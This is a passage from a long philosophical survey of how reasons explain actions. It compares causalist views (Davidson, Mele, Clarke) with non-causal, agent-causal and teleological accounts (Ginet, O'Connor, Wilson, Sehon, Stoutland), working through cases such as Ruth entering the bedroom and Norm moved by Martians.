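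Fritts doesn't have to rely on this test alone. If we stopped the first shopper on his way and asked where he was going, he would mention only avocados, while the second would presumably mention yoghurt too. So Capraru's case refutes the simple test, but not every account that uses counterfactuals. The customer at the egg stand shows how hard it would be to find a better test. If asked, she would say she was going for eggs, and since she really does want omelettes, she might well be annoyed if the stand had run out. Fritts needs to say which counterfactuals count, and it is difficult to choose them without already knowing that she went to see the seller.

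### Do causal theories fail in the same way?

Some of them do. Lewis also proposed a theory of causation, and in its simplest form one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Imagine again that Tom and another boy throw stones at a window, but this time the other boy's stone is just behind Tom's when Tom's breaks the window. If Tom hadn't thrown his stone, the other would have broken the window a moment later, so by the simple theory Tom's throw was not a cause. Philosophers call this preemption. A causalist who relied on the simple theory would be wrong about the avocados for the same reason as Fritts.

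Capraru comes close to this mistake himself. He says that if we could remove only Amelie's Carol reason and leave her Steve reason alone, she would still not travel to see Steve. Nothing guarantees this, because without the Carol reason Amelie might start to think about who else lives in Chicago.

More careful versions of the theory do better. Interventionists explain causation by what would happen if we changed one thing while controlling others, so they can hold the backup fixed. The shopper didn't look at his list. If we cancel the discount and also keep him from looking at the list, he stays at home, so the avocados count as a cause of his trip. Fritts could use the same method without circularity, since we can know that he didn't look at the list without knowing why he went shopping. But she would then be identifying operative reasons by a method designed to identify causes, and she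 would find it hard to explain why her account isn't causal.

Fritts faces a version of this complaint from Bradford Skow, who argues that nearly all explanations of events are at least partly causal, because facts about what would have made a difference to an event are facts about its causes. She replies that Davidson and most causalists mean something stronger, that a cause *produces* its effect. An activity might make a difference to what someone does without producing it.

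This is a reasonable defence, but it also gives causalists a way to handle backup reasons. If causes produce their effects, Tom broke the window because his stone hit the glass, whatever the other stone would have done. Likewise, the thought of avocados produced the shopper's trip to the supermarket, and he never thought of yoghurt. The egg stand is harder because the customer has both the seller and the omelettes in mind as she sets out. A causalist has to say that only one of these thoughts produced her trip, and nobody has yet identified anything in her that corresponds to the stone hitting the glass.

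## The woman who enters the bedroom: Ginet's intentions, and agents as causes

Ruth has left her glasses in the bedroom where her friend Theo is asleep, and she wants them back. She also wants to wake Theo for his company, but she knows he needs the sleep and so has some desire not to wake him. She goes in, believing that she will get the glasses and wake him by doing so. She has two reasons for going in, but she may be acting only on her desire for the glasses.

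The case comes from the American philosopher Carl Ginet, and this version of it, apart from the names, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. Ginet looks for Ruth's operative reason in what she intends as she goes in. On his account, she enters the room because she wants her glasses if two conditions hold:

1. Before entering, she had a desire to get her glasses.
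2. While entering, she remembers that desire and intends of her entering that it satisfy the desire or help to satisfy it.

The second condition requires an intention about this particular act of entering. Ruth may intend all morning to get her glasses back at some point and still go in only to wake Theo. To be going in for the glasses, she must intend *of her going in* that it get them for her. (George Wilson, another non-causalist, uses such intentions in a similar way.) Her desire to wake Theo isn't her reason if she doesn't intend of her entering that it satisfy that desire. She expects to wake him, but she can expect this without intending it, just as Anna expects on Monday to annoy the man next door without intending to. If Ruth intends her entering to do both, she has two operative reasons.

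So the content of her intention, or what she intends her action to achieve, distinguishes the two desires. Neither condition requires her desire to cause her to go in. The account also copes well with the man who goes to the supermarket for avocados. He intends of his trip that it get him avocados and has no intention about yoghurt, while a shopper who goes for both has intentions about both. We don't need to work out what either of them would have done if the shop had cancelled the discount. Capraru thinks this account lets non-causalists meet Davidson's challenge "rather easily".

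### Free actions without causes

Ginet wanted a non-causal account because of his views about free will. He is an incompatibilist, which means he thinks that an action can't be free if earlier events and the laws of nature determined it. In *Reasons Explanation of Action* (1990), a chapter of his book *On Action*, he answers an argument against incompatibilism that runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes act freely for reasons.
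2. If someone acts for a reason, earlier events determined what she did.
3. So an action can be free even though earlier events determined it.

Ginet rejects the second step. His two conditions don't imply that Ruth's earlier state made it inevitable that she would go in. She might have had exactly the same desires and stayed in the corridor.

A causalist could reject that step. Many causes make their effects more likely without making them inevitable, as smoking does with lung cancer, and Ruth's desire might have caused her to go in even though there was a chance that it wouldn't. Ginet thinks this isn't enough for freedom. If her desire had a 70 per cent chance of causing her to go in, then in his view whether she went in was a matter of luck and not up to her.

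He therefore holds that the actions for which people are morally responsible have no causes. In 2016 he argued that if every explanation by reasons were also causal, people would be responsible only for things they did for no reason, which he called preposterous. The argument is valid, but causalists can reject his premise about responsibility instead. People are plainly responsible for much of what they do for reasons, so if explanations by reasons are causal, responsibility can't require actions without causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument by Justin Capes that a person may be able to do otherwise even when her action has causes, as long as they don't determine it.

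Ginet's worry about luck also seems to apply to his own view. If nothing causes Ruth to go in, it is hard to see why her going in is any more up to her than if something had caused it without guaranteeing it. He answers that every action either is or begins with a simple mental act, such as willing one's legs to move, and that such acts have an "actish" quality, so that it feels to Ruth *as if* she is making the act happen. In a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, Ginet writes that he makes his own free mental acts occur "not by causing them, but simply by being their subject".

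Critics object that a feeling of control is not control. Ginet allows that someone could produce an event with the actish quality by stimulating Ruth's brain directly, when she had no relevant desire or intention. It would be odd to count that event as something she did. This is a problem for Ginet's theory of what actions are, but it doesn't affect his answer to Davidson. Someone could believe that all actions have causes and still hold that the content of an intention makes one reason operative.

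Ginet is more accommodating about unfree actions. According to Capraru, he is willing to entertain both basic and essential causalism for them. If Ruth went in under an irresistible compulsion to have her glasses, her desire for them might be her reason because it caused her to go in, but if she went in freely, it would be her reason because of what she intended. This division is awkward because people who ask why she went in rarely know whether she could have resisted, and they don't seem to be asking two different questions.

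### Is the intention idle?

The main objection to Ginet is that the intention he describes might merely accompany the action. Alfred Mele and other causalists imagine that Ruth meets both conditions, but that her desire to wake Theo, of which she is fully aware, helps cause her entry while her desire for the glasses does not. They deny that she is then acting on her desire for the glasses. Randolph Clarke wrote in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that one doesn't make it so just by intending it to be so.

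We can imagine Mele's case in two ways. In the more familiar one, the glasses are an excuse. Ruth could easily do without them for another hour, but she is lonely, and she tells herself that she is only going in to fetch them. Most people would say that she is going in to wake Theo. Ginet could agree and say that she intends her entry to wake him but doesn't admit it to herself. But then he needs to explain what makes it true that she has this intention. A causalist will answer that the intention causes her to go in. The same problem arises with Adrian, who gives his friend money in order to look generous, and with the customer who believes she is going to the egg stand for eggs.

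In the stranger version, Ruth has no hidden intention. She sincerely intends her entry to get her the glasses, but her desire for them happens to have no effect on whether she goes in. The right verdict is less clear here. It may help to compare a novelist who dedicates a book to her mother, although a former lover inspired it. Writing "For my mother" makes her mother the book's dedicatee but not its inspiration. For Ginet, a reason becomes operative much as someone becomes a book's dedicatee, whereas for causalists it is more like being the inspiration.

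The comparison is unfair to Ginet in one respect. A dedication makes no difference to the rest of the book, but someone who intends to get her glasses will look for them once she is inside and leave when she has found them. Someone who intends to wake her friend will sit on the bed and talk to him. But if Ginet appeals to these differences to show that the intention isn't idle, he seems to be describing its effects. Hugh McCann, also a non-causalist, objects that a person can have an intention of the kind Ginet describes and fail to carry it out. On McCann's view, Ruth's going in must be her carrying out the intention, not just something she does while she has it.

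Ginet's conditions also involve some causation, since he requires Ruth to *remember* her desire. Many philosophers think that nobody can remember something unless it has left a trace in them. That would causally connect her desire to her memory of it, but not to her going in, so it doesn't answer Mele.

Ginet defended his account against Clarke in 2008 and again in 2016. He still held that if Ruth intends of her entry that it help to satisfy her desire for the glasses, this is enough to make it true that she went in to satisfy that desire, and that her having this intention doesn't entail any causal connection between the desire and the entry. Between these two defences, Clarke argued in *Because She Wanted To* (2010) that the first had failed to adequately address the chief problems with Ginet's view.

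The dispute is more or less at a standoff. Mele is a causalist, so his verdict on his own case is weak evidence unless non-causalists share it. McCann's complaint is stronger evidence because he is not a causalist, but it supports only the claim that the intention must be connected with the action, not that the *desire* must be.

### The reason for the intention

A different difficulty is that people also form intentions for reasons. If Ruth's reason for going in depends on an intention, we can ask why she formed that intention. If the answer appeals to a second intention about the first, we can ask the same question about the second, and so on without end.

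McCann starts from decisions. When Ruth decides to go in, she forms an intention to go in *for the sake of getting her glasses*. The goal is already part of what she decides, so she doesn't need another intention to connect her decision with her reason. This seems to stop the regress, at least where someone makes a decision. Ginet offered a similar account of decisions in 2008. Causalists will again say that the desire must help cause the decision.

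McCann's approach also deals with an objection to how Ginet states his second condition. Ginet requires Ruth to have an intention about her own desire. But people fetching their glasses are usually thinking about the glasses, not their desires, and it seems Ruth could act on her desire even if she intended only to get the glasses. This doesn't refute Ginet, because he offers his conditions only as *sufficient* for acting on a desire. But if most people don't have such complicated intentions, his account won't apply to most of what they do. Ginet considered a similar worry in 2016, asking whether his condition holds as widely as it must if uncaused responsible actions are common.

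Mele's objection about decisions with many reasons is harder to answer. Someone choosing a flat may take it because of the rent, the light, the quiet street, the short walk to work and a dozen other things. It isn't plausible that each of them is part of what she intends when she decides. A defender could say that the content of an intention needn't be conscious, and that she could list her reasons if asked. But she could probably also list attractions of the flat that made no difference to her decision, so we would still need to know why the content of her intention includes some attractions and not others.

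### The agent as the cause

Some incompatibilists agree with Ginet that earlier events don't determine free actions, but think such actions must involve some causing. They think that when Ruth freely goes in, she herself brings something about. This is agent causation, which is causation by an agent that doesn't reduce to causation by events or states in the agent. When a stone breaks a window, we usually take the cause to be an event, the stone's hitting the glass. Agent-causalists deny that we can always replace Ruth as the cause with an event in the same way, such as her remembering where she left her glasses.

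Thomas Reid held a view of this sort in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Chisholm revived it in the twentieth. Timothy O'Connor, one of its leading recent defenders, writes in *Agent causation* that people are better described as "not wholly moved movers" than as unmoved ones. On his view, reasons influence people but don't produce their free decisions.

According to O'Connor, what Ruth causes is an intention, and her decision *is* her causing it. Botham, in *Free Will*, sets out O'Connor's conditions for acting on a desire. If we apply them to Ruth, she goes in to satisfy her desire for the glasses if:

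1. Before going in, she wants the glasses and believes that going in will help to satisfy this desire.
2. She herself causes an intention that triggers her going in, namely an intention to go in here and now so as to satisfy the desire.
3. While she is going in, she still wants the glasses and intends of her going in that it help to satisfy this desire.
4. The intention that she has while going in is a direct continuation of the one she caused, and it keeps her going until she has finished, without a deviant causal chain.

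The third condition is close to Ginet's. The second and fourth improve on his account by requiring that the intention start and sustain her entry into the bedroom. This meets McCann's demand that she carry out her intention. Swinburne (2012), in *Agent Causation*, goes further and holds that to have an intention in acting *is* to exercise causal power intentionally. On that view, the intention could not merely accompany her action.

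But in O'Connor's account, the agent's causing an intention doesn't determine which reason she acts for. Suppose that Ruth goes in to wake Theo instead. All four conditions still hold once we replace the desire for the glasses with the desire to wake him. Ruth causes an intention in both cases. The difference is that the first is an intention to satisfy her desire for the glasses, and the second is an intention to satisfy her desire to wake Theo. So the content of the intention still determines which reason she acts for, as it does in Ginet's account.

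### A desire that does nothing

O'Connor gives the intention a causal role, so critics have asked whether the *desire* has one too. Botham discusses a case from Richard Feldman and Andrei Buckareff in which a neuroscientist leaves one of a person's desires in place but prevents it from having any effect on the start of her action. In Ruth's case, the neuroscientist would block the effect of her desire for the glasses and let her desire to wake Theo operate normally. Ruth then causes an intention to go in so as to satisfy her desire for the glasses, and she goes in. Feldman and Buckareff conclude that O'Connor's conditions are met even though the desire for the glasses is not a reason for which she acted. Clarke made much the same argument in 2003.

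Botham replies that they have assumed causalism instead of arguing for it. He imagines Sam, who opens a window to get some fresh air and also wants a bug out of the room. When a friend tells Sam that his desire for fresh air did not cause him to open the window, Sam says that this doesn't matter, because he set out to get some fresh air and he got it.

Botham is right that the case alone doesn't prove causalism, but Sam's protest is little evidence against it. In choice blindness experiments, people confidently explained choices they hadn't made, and someone who was wrong about his reason would probably protest in the same way.

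The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more general objection to O'Connor. Suppose lightning starts a brush fire, and probably wouldn't have if a drought hadn't dried out the brush. We can explain why the lightning started the fire by citing the dryness. The truth of this explanation doesn't depend on some special feature of the fire, and the dryness wouldn't explain anything if it had no causal role. Yet O'Connor thinks that Ruth's desire can explain why she caused her intention simply because the intention has the right content. He could fairly reply that intentions are about things and fires aren't, so we should expect a difference. But he would still need to say how a desire explains an intention that is about it.

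Botham also suggests that agent-causalists can avoid the problem by allowing reasons to contribute causally to a free decision without producing it. If he hands a rope to a friend who loves tying knots, and the friend decides to tie a figure-eight, handing over the rope has contributed to the decision, but only the friend has produced the intention to tie that knot. Similarly, O'Connor says that reasons give people tendencies to act in certain ways, while it remains up to them which tendency they act on. If we add to O'Connor's conditions that the desire must contribute causally, Feldman and Buckareff's case no longer satisfies them.

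The new condition still doesn't identify the agent's reason. Botham accepts that Sam's desire to be rid of the bug may help cause him to open the window, but denies that Sam opens it *in order to* be rid of the bug, because he doesn't intend that. Similarly, Ruth's wish for company might make her quicker to notice that she needs her glasses, and she might then go in only to get them. Her wish for company would then have helped cause her to go in without being her reason for doing so.

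This is a problem for essential causalism as well. A causalist can say that the wish for company didn't cause Ruth's entry in the right way, since it affected what she noticed but didn't guide her once she had set off. That is plausible, but it relies on "the right way", which Davidson despaired of spelling out. Someone who appeals to the content of Ruth's intention can simply say that she wasn't going in for company.

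### Reasons and agents as joint causes

Clarke prefers a view on which both the agent and her reasons cause the action. Helen Steward, another agent-causalist, also allows events to help cause free actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leo is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie, and sees reasons for each. There is some chance that recognising the reasons for telling the truth will cause him to decide to tell it, and some chance that recognising the reasons for lying will cause him to decide to lie. But neither decision will occur unless Leo causes it. If he decides to tell the truth, both he and his recognition of the reasons for telling it cause the decision.

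On this view, Ruth and her awareness that she can get her glasses jointly cause her to go in, while her awareness that she will wake Theo is not a cause. That is Davidson's answer to his challenge, with Ruth added as a further cause. Her causal role may help to explain why she acts freely, but which reason she acts for still depends on which awareness causes her to go in. Philosophers disagree about whether causation by agents and causation by mental states can combine in this way.

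Clarke's earlier view, from 1993, would give the agent a larger role. On that view, an agent causes her reason to cause her action. Ruth would bring it about that her desire for the glasses, and not her desire for company, sends her into the room. This is the only one of these theories on which the agent's causing selects the reason, and it fits the way people sometimes talk about *choosing* to act on one reason. But it is still a causalist answer to Davidson, because the desire for the glasses is operative in virtue of causing her to go in. Ruth's role explains why that desire did so and the other didn't. If she had a reason for making one desire effective and not the other, we have to ask how *that* reason became operative. If she had none, her choice between her reasons looks arbitrary.

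### What does the agent add?

Davidson thought that agent causation either led to an absurdity or explained nothing. His argument concerns basic actions, which are actions that a person doesn't perform by performing some other action. Suppose that Ruth's decision to go in is one. As Botham reconstructs the argument, it goes like this:

1. If Ruth causes her decision, her causing it is either a separate event from the decision or the same event.
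2. If it is a separate event and also an action, she makes her decision by doing something else, so the decision isn't basic after all.
3. If it is a separate event but not an action, she causes something without doing anything, which is absurd.
4. If it is the same event, saying that she caused her decision tells us no more than that she made it.

O'Connor rejects the assumption that agents cause their own actions. On his view, Ruth causes an intention, and her decision is her causing of it. In the same way, when Tom breaks a window, he causes the window to break, but he doesn't also cause his breaking of it. Chisholm accepted for a time that if Ruth is responsible for causing something, she must also cause her causing of it, which leads to an infinite series of causings, all occurring at once. O'Connor and Botham avoid the series because they hold that nothing causes Ruth's causing of her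 intention.

This answers the dilemma, but it raises another version of Davidson's complaint that nothing has been explained. Ginet asks what detectable difference there is between Ruth causing a mental event and the event simply occurring in her, undetermined and with its actish quality. Botham replies that Ginet is asking agent-causalists to analyse something they take to be basic. He thinks we have good reason to accept agent causation anyway, because someone who acts freely must be the ultimate source of something that happens, and Ginet's theory doesn't ensure this.

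Any theory has to take something as basic, so agent-causalists' inability to analyse agent causation isn't a decisive objection. But we need a reason to believe in agent causation, and Botham's reason concerns freedom. We don't need agent causation if we only want to know whether Ruth went in for her glasses or to wake Theo.

### Why now?

C. D. Broad raised a different objection in 1952. Ruth is a person, and people don't happen at particular times as events do. If Ruth, who has been alive for forty years, is the cause of her intention, it is puzzling that the intention occurs at ten past nine this morning. Broad asked how an event could be determined to happen on a certain date if nothing in its total cause had a date. Ted Honderich similarly asked why an agent who causes a decision isn't causing it throughout her career.

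Botham doubts Broad's assumption that any event that happens at a particular time must have another event among its causes. Some people believe that God created the universe without any earlier event, and Botham doesn't think they are obviously unreasonable. It would be surprising, though, if the case for human agency had to depend on an example like that.

His other reply is better. Agent-causalists can accept Broad's assumption, because they can allow events to contribute to what Ruth does without producing it. At nine minutes past nine she picked up a newspaper and found that she couldn't read it. Before that, she had no thought of fetching her glasses, so she couldn't have formed an intention to go in and get them, which explains why she didn't form it last week or when she got up.

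It doesn't explain why she formed the intention at ten past nine and not a minute later. O'Connor says there may be no explanation if one moment was as good as another. Any theory on which free actions are undetermined may have to say something similar.

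## The man moved by Martians: Wilson and Sehon on purposes

Ruth wants her glasses and goes into the bedroom. Davidson connects the two by saying that the want caused her to go in. George Wilson instead proposed that her going in "was for the purpose of satisfying" the want. This is a teleological explanation, which means it cites the goal the behaviour is directed at. Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, takes it as Wilson's reply to Davidson's challenge.

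Wilson starts from wants and beliefs, as Davidson does. In the outline that Barry quotes, a want gives a person a potential objective, and a belief about means gives her a potential plan. Ruth has two potential objectives, getting her glasses and waking Theo, and a potential plan for each that involves going in. When she goes in for her glasses, getting them becomes the actual objective of her action, while waking Theo remains a potential one.

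With some qualifications, Wilson treats these statements as equivalent:

1. Ruth went in in order to get her glasses.
2. She went in for the purpose of getting her glasses.
3. In going in, she intended to get her glasses.
4. She went in with the intention of getting her glasses.

He then explains the intention much as Ginet does. Ruth intends *of this very movement* that it get her the glasses.

Davidson could accept all four statements and add that they are true because Ruth's want caused her to go in. Speaks thinks Wilson would hardly have met the challenge if his only reply were that "in order to" can't be reduced to causes. But Speaks also finds a better reply in Wilson. Davidson needed a cause to link Ruth's attitudes to her action because a belief about means is usually about a kind of action, such as going into bedrooms. An intention about this particular movement is already linked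 to that movement.

Mele objected to Ginet that such an intention might be idle. Wilson can answer this because, on his view, Ruth has the intention only if she is consciously directing her movement at the glasses. His answer rules out an idle intention, but it relies on the notion of directing, which he doesn't explain in terms of beliefs, desires or causes.

According to Capraru, though, Wilson hinted that basic causalism could be right and mainly wanted to reject conceptual causalism. On that reading, Ruth's want may well have caused her to go in, but people who say that she went in for her glasses aren't talking about causes.

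### Petrol or a drink?

Scott Sehon rejects all three forms of causalism. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, Sehon (2008) calls everyday explanations of action "irreducibly teleological" and holds that they cite the state of affairs towards which the agent was directing her behaviour. He accepts that actions have causes. When a woman walks to the cooler for a beer, something she senses sets off events in her brain and nervous system that make her legs move. But on his view, we aren't describing any of those events when we say that she went to get a beer.

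Sehon adapts Davidson's principle of charity to identify people's goals. He assumes that people generally act in ways that suit their goals, and that their goals have some value from their point of view. An interpreter therefore finds the goal that makes someone's behaviour most reasonable by looking for one that the behaviour serves well and that is worth pursuing, given everything else the interpreter knows about the person.

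One of Sehon's examples is about a man called Bob, who drives to a petrol station. He needs petrol and would also like a fizzy drink, and the station sells both. Suppose that he is going only for the petrol. Sehon's method applies to him like this:

1. We ask whether the drive is a good way to achieve each goal. It is, so this doesn't decide between them.
2. We ask which goal is worth more to Bob. If his tank is nearly empty, it is probably the petrol, but he might care about both equally.
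3. We ask what he would do if things were different. If someone offered to deliver petrol to his house, he would stay at home. If someone offered to deliver only a drink, he would still go.
4. We choose the goal that makes the best sense of all this behaviour, actual and imagined. Staying at home once the petrol is on its way makes sense for a man who was going for petrol, but not for one who was going for a drink.

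We can also ask what Bob would have done if he had needed to act differently to reach his goal. If this station had run out of petrol, he would have driven to another.

The third step matters more than the second. Amelie may believe that seeing Steve, who is ill, is the better reason to go to Chicago, and still go only to see Carol. If we looked only for her most valuable goal, we would choose the wrong one. But if Carol had been in Boston, Amelie would have gone there instead, and only the goal of seeing Carol makes sense of that.

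A goal can be the wrong one to attribute to someone even if her behaviour serves it perfectly. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, gives the example of Sally, who presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that she has to submit immediately. Pressing that key may be the best way to delete a file. But people who know Sally know that the paper mattered to her and that she isn't impulsive. Their view of her stays simpler, and makes her more rational overall, if they assume she pressed the key by mistake while trying to save the file.

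An unsigned paper, *Refutation of: Scott Sehon's The Irreducible Teleological Explanation*, objects that we can't know how Bob would respond to a delivery of petrol unless we already know why he is going. This is too strong, because we could phone him and offer to bring him some, or remember what he did the last time somebody offered.

Backup reasons cause more trouble, as they did for Fritts. With petrol on its way, Bob might notice that he is thirsty and go anyway. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point about Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Even if Joe would have turned it up with his wife out shopping, which seems to suggest that he did it to scare the cat, he may still have done it to annoy her, because what he would do in her absence depends on what other reasons he has.

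Sehon can cope with this better than Fritts could, because he thinks that facts about what people would have done are true because of their goals, not the other way round. So for Sehon, what Joe would have done with his wife out of the house is only evidence about his goal, and that evidence can be misleading.

This also helps with a case of Barry's. The cat has settled on Robyn's keyboard, and Robyn is so afraid of it that she has less than a 5 per cent chance of bringing herself to do anything about it. To her own surprise, she waves her hand and the cat jumps off. In most such situations she would have done nothing, yet she plainly waved in order to move the cat. If her goal is a fact about what she actually did, it doesn't matter that she would rarely have found the courage.

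But Davidson asked what makes it true that Bob is driving to the station for petrol, and Sehon answers that Bob is directing his driving at getting petrol. Whether this answers Davidson's question depends partly on whether we can say anything more about directing.

### Could goals be causes after all?

The obvious causalist suggestion is that directing one's driving at petrol is just being caused to drive by a want and a belief about petrol. Sehon's best-known argument against this uses deviant causal chains. In his version of the climber's case, which Hwang (2021) retells, a philosopher at a conference wants to disrupt the speaker by knocking over a glass of water, and the thought of doing so agitates him so much that he shakes and knocks the glass over. Like the climber, he does nothing in order to get what he wants.

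Sehon adds a method for constructing more of these cases. We start with any want and any belief about how to satisfy it, and suppose that having them agitates the person into an involuntary movement that happens to be the right one. Hwang tries to rule out such cases by requiring that the person have thought of the movement as an option, but then describes a philosopher who knows that strong emotion makes him twitch and that his twitching would disrupt the speaker. This philosopher may have thought of twitching as an option and still not twitch on purpose.

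Ruling out nervousness altogether is no better. As Löhrer points out, some people do their best in a competition or an exam only because their intention to do well makes them nervous. These people are certainly acting, even though their intention leads to their performance partly by making them nervous.

These cases show that nobody has managed the reduction, not that nobody could. Sehon also has a more general argument, which Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, sets out and criticises. In outline:

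1. Physical science will eventually give a complete causal history of every bodily movement, and it will mention only physical states.
2. So if a belief causes a movement, the belief must be one of those physical states, presumably a state of the brain.
3. Beliefs are not brain states. We can't reduce kinds of belief to kinds of brain state, or even identify each particular belief with a particular brain state.
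4. So beliefs don't cause movements.
5. Beliefs do help to explain what people do, so they must explain it in some other way.

Davidson would reject the third step, because anomalous monism identifies each mental event with a physical one. The lack of a common causal story matters when we look for laws connecting kinds of belief with kinds of brain state. If everyone who goes out for petrol had some physical state in common, we might identify that state with having the goal. In *Teleological Realism*, a review of Sehon's 2005 book of the same name, Walden notes that philosophers have looked for such connections for decades without success. Sehon doesn't think we need them. Our mental lives depend on physical facts because we are made of physical particles, and this can be true even if the people who have a certain goal have no physical state in common.

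Natural selection doesn't provide the common story either. It can explain why cats arch their backs when frightened, since cats that did so presumably survived more often. But people use contraception, and they don't do it to have more descendants. Sehon thinks selection can explain a wasp's behaviour, and he denies that the wasp is an agent with goals of its own. He thinks a cat probably is an agent, because it has a rich enough set of goals and some of them, such as being let outside, are plainly of value to it.

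Where to draw this line is disputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a spider that walks across a table, directing its legs towards getting to the other side. The movements have a purpose for the spider, so a kind of teleological explanation applies to them, though they are actions only in a weak sense. If spiders can direct their legs without having values or reasons, directing requires less rationality than Sehon claims.

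Walden suspects that Sehon's explanations are really causal. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus travels to Sparta because he wants to find his father. We could also say that he travels in order to find his father, but once we know about the want, the goal seems to add nothing. Sehon replies that the two statements have different implications. If the want caused the trip, then Telemachus wouldn't have gone to Sparta without it. If he went in order to find his father, it is also true that he would have gone to Troy if finding his father had required that.

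Walden finds the second implication odd, because we asked why Telemachus went to *Sparta*, and hearing that he would have gone anywhere doesn't help. But it does help a little, since a man who went to Sparta for the feasting wouldn't have gone to Troy. A better objection is that a causalist can accept the implication too. If Telemachus had believed that his father was in Troy, that belief and his desire would have caused him to go there. So the implication doesn't show that the explanation is non-causal.

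### Norm climbs a ladder

Norm's hat is on the roof, and he intends to climb a ladder and fetch it. Martians read his mind, paralyse his body, and then send electrical jolts to his muscles and joints so that his body climbs the ladder just as he planned. If they see any sign that he is about to change his mind, they will release him at once and he will be back to normal.

Mele's case poses a dilemma for anyone who explains action by goals instead of causes. Climbing the ladder suits Norm's goal, the goal is of value to him, and he would have done something else if he had needed to. So on Sehon's account he seems to be climbing the ladder. But it is natural to think that the Martians are climbing it with his body. If Sehon agrees that Norm isn't acting, he has to say what is missing, and the tempting answer is that Norm isn't causing his own movements in the normal way.

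Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting. Suppose Norm had intended to shoot somebody, and the Martians had moved his finger on the trigger as he planned. Sehon thinks we would hold him fully responsible, and he takes this as evidence that the shooting was Norm's action. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that anyone who doubts that Norm squeezed the trigger will also doubt that he is responsible for squeezing it. We might well condemn Norm for having been about to murder someone, but we would then be blaming him for what he intended.

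Sehon's second reply is about Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors put a tiny device in the finger that can move it in all the ways she used to. Another device, in her brain, detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then makes the finger move just as she planned. Sehon says we would treat these movements like any of her other actions.

The reviewer disagrees and imagines Jaya, whose disorder prevents her intentions from moving her body. A computer detects her intentions and moves her body for her. The reviewer thinks that Jaya forms an intention to raise her hand, but the computer raises it. Sehon's verdict on Jane seems more natural, and it should apply to Jaya too. Her equipment works like the implant that carries signals past a damaged nerve in the climber's arm.

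The Martians are more like the superhero who opens the climber's fingers, since Norm's body climbs the ladder only because someone else has decided to help him. Sehon denies that this matters. His alternative would be to explain why it matters without mentioning causes, which looks difficult.

It isn't clear that causalists can explain the case either. Barry writes that Norm's goals are not causally related to what he does, because the Martians' wish to help is what moves him. But the Martians move him up the ladder because they have found out that he intends to climb it, so his intention is one of the causes of the climbing. A causalist who denies that he is acting must therefore say that his intention didn't cause his movements in the right way. The case shows that having a suitable purpose may not be enough for acting, but it doesn't show that Davidson's kind of cause is what is missing.

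Some teleologists concede that outside interference can prevent Norm's movements from being his action, but maintain that his purpose is indispensable in explaining what he does when nobody interferes. Schueler, in *Interpretative Explanations*, grants that actions often consist of events that can be explained causally when described in physical terms. On this view, causes can help determine whether Norm acted at all, but they don't show whether he was climbing for his hat or for the view.

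### When Norm hasn't made up his mind

The reviewer had earlier proposed a version in which the Martians act sooner. Norm hasn't thought about the ladder and has neither a desire nor an intention to climb it. He is just about to form both when the Martians paralyse him and make his body climb. Sehon agrees that Norm isn't acting in this case, and his account implies the same. Norm would be baffled to find himself walking to the ladder and going up it, and we couldn't make sense of his bafflement if we said he was climbing in order to get his hat.

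The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that people often surprise themselves. Someone deep in thought about philosophy may be amazed to find himself by the stove, while his companion knows that he came for the freshly baked cookies. This is fair about surprise in general, but the two cases aren't very similar. The man in the kitchen will probably say "Oh, of course" when someone mentions the cookies, whereas Norm will say that he has no idea what his legs are doing.

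The reviewer then changes the case again, so that Norm wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage but hasn't yet decided to do either when the Martians move him up the ladder. The reviewer expects Sehon to say that Norm is acting, because Norm has the relevant desire, and asks how simply adding a desire could turn something that happens to Norm into something he does.

Sehon doesn't have to say this. A man who is still wondering whether to fetch his hat or clean the garage would also be baffled if his legs set off for the ladder. But then the important difference between this version and the first is that in the first, Norm intends to climb. If this intention is what makes the climbing reasonable from his point of view, Sehon has to rely on what people intend, as Wilson and Ginet do, and not only on how well their behaviour fits their desires and values.

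Barry has a case in which the manipulation comes even earlier. Marti has decided to stop seeing Evan, a powerful hypnotist. He makes her want to impress him and believe that only hockey tickets will do it, so she buys some. The purchase suits her new goal, and she would have bought baseball tickets if those had been what impressed him. Barry thinks that she doesn't act intentionally, and that Sehon's account is therefore wrong. Most people would probably say that she buys the tickets intentionally but that Evan has wronged her by giving her the goal. Her desire also causes the purchase, so causalists who agree with Barry that she doesn't act intentionally have the same problem.

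### Waving to a friend

Frederick Stoutland agrees with Sehon that physical science can't replace everyday explanations of action. But he denies that these explanations always cite a goal, and he thinks many of them are causal.

I wave to a friend across the street because she waved to me. In Stoutland's view, my reason is her wave, which has already happened, and I am not waving as a means to anything. We could invent a goal for me, such as letting her know I have seen her, but he thinks that would distort what I was doing. He says the same about comforting a child who has fallen off her bicycle, and about his morning swim, which he takes because he enjoys it. Speaks raises a similar problem for Wilson, who seems to need a further purpose for every intentional action, including actions done for their own sake.

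Stoutland allows that the wave has a purpose in one sense. Calling it a wave already says what I meant by moving my arm, since I could have made the same movement to try to stop a taxi. But he thinks this tells us what I was doing, not why I was doing it. The distinction isn't always so sharp. If someone asks why I am moving my arm, "I'm waving to a friend" is a good explanation, as Anscombe and Thompson would insist. Still, it doesn't explain why I am waving to her, whereas "because she waved" does so without mentioning a goal.

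Stoutland also criticizes Sehon's assumption that causal explanations belong to physical science and depend on laws. Stoutland prefers Anscombe's idea that an effect derives from its cause, whether or not any law connects them. Klaus gives money to a beggar because she looks poor to him. She may be rich, and he may walk past the next beggar. Stoutland still counts the explanation as causal, because on this occasion Klaus's giving came from how he saw her, and he would not have given if he hadn't seen her that way.

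Stoutland therefore rejects the second step of Sehon's argument about brain states. Neuroscience can explain why Klaus's arm moved as it did, and Klaus's view of the beggar can explain why he gave her money. Stoutland compares this to someone jumping from a high window. The law of gravity explains the event as the fall of an object, but not as a jump. The two explanations of what Klaus did can likewise both be causal and complete, because they explain the event under different descriptions.

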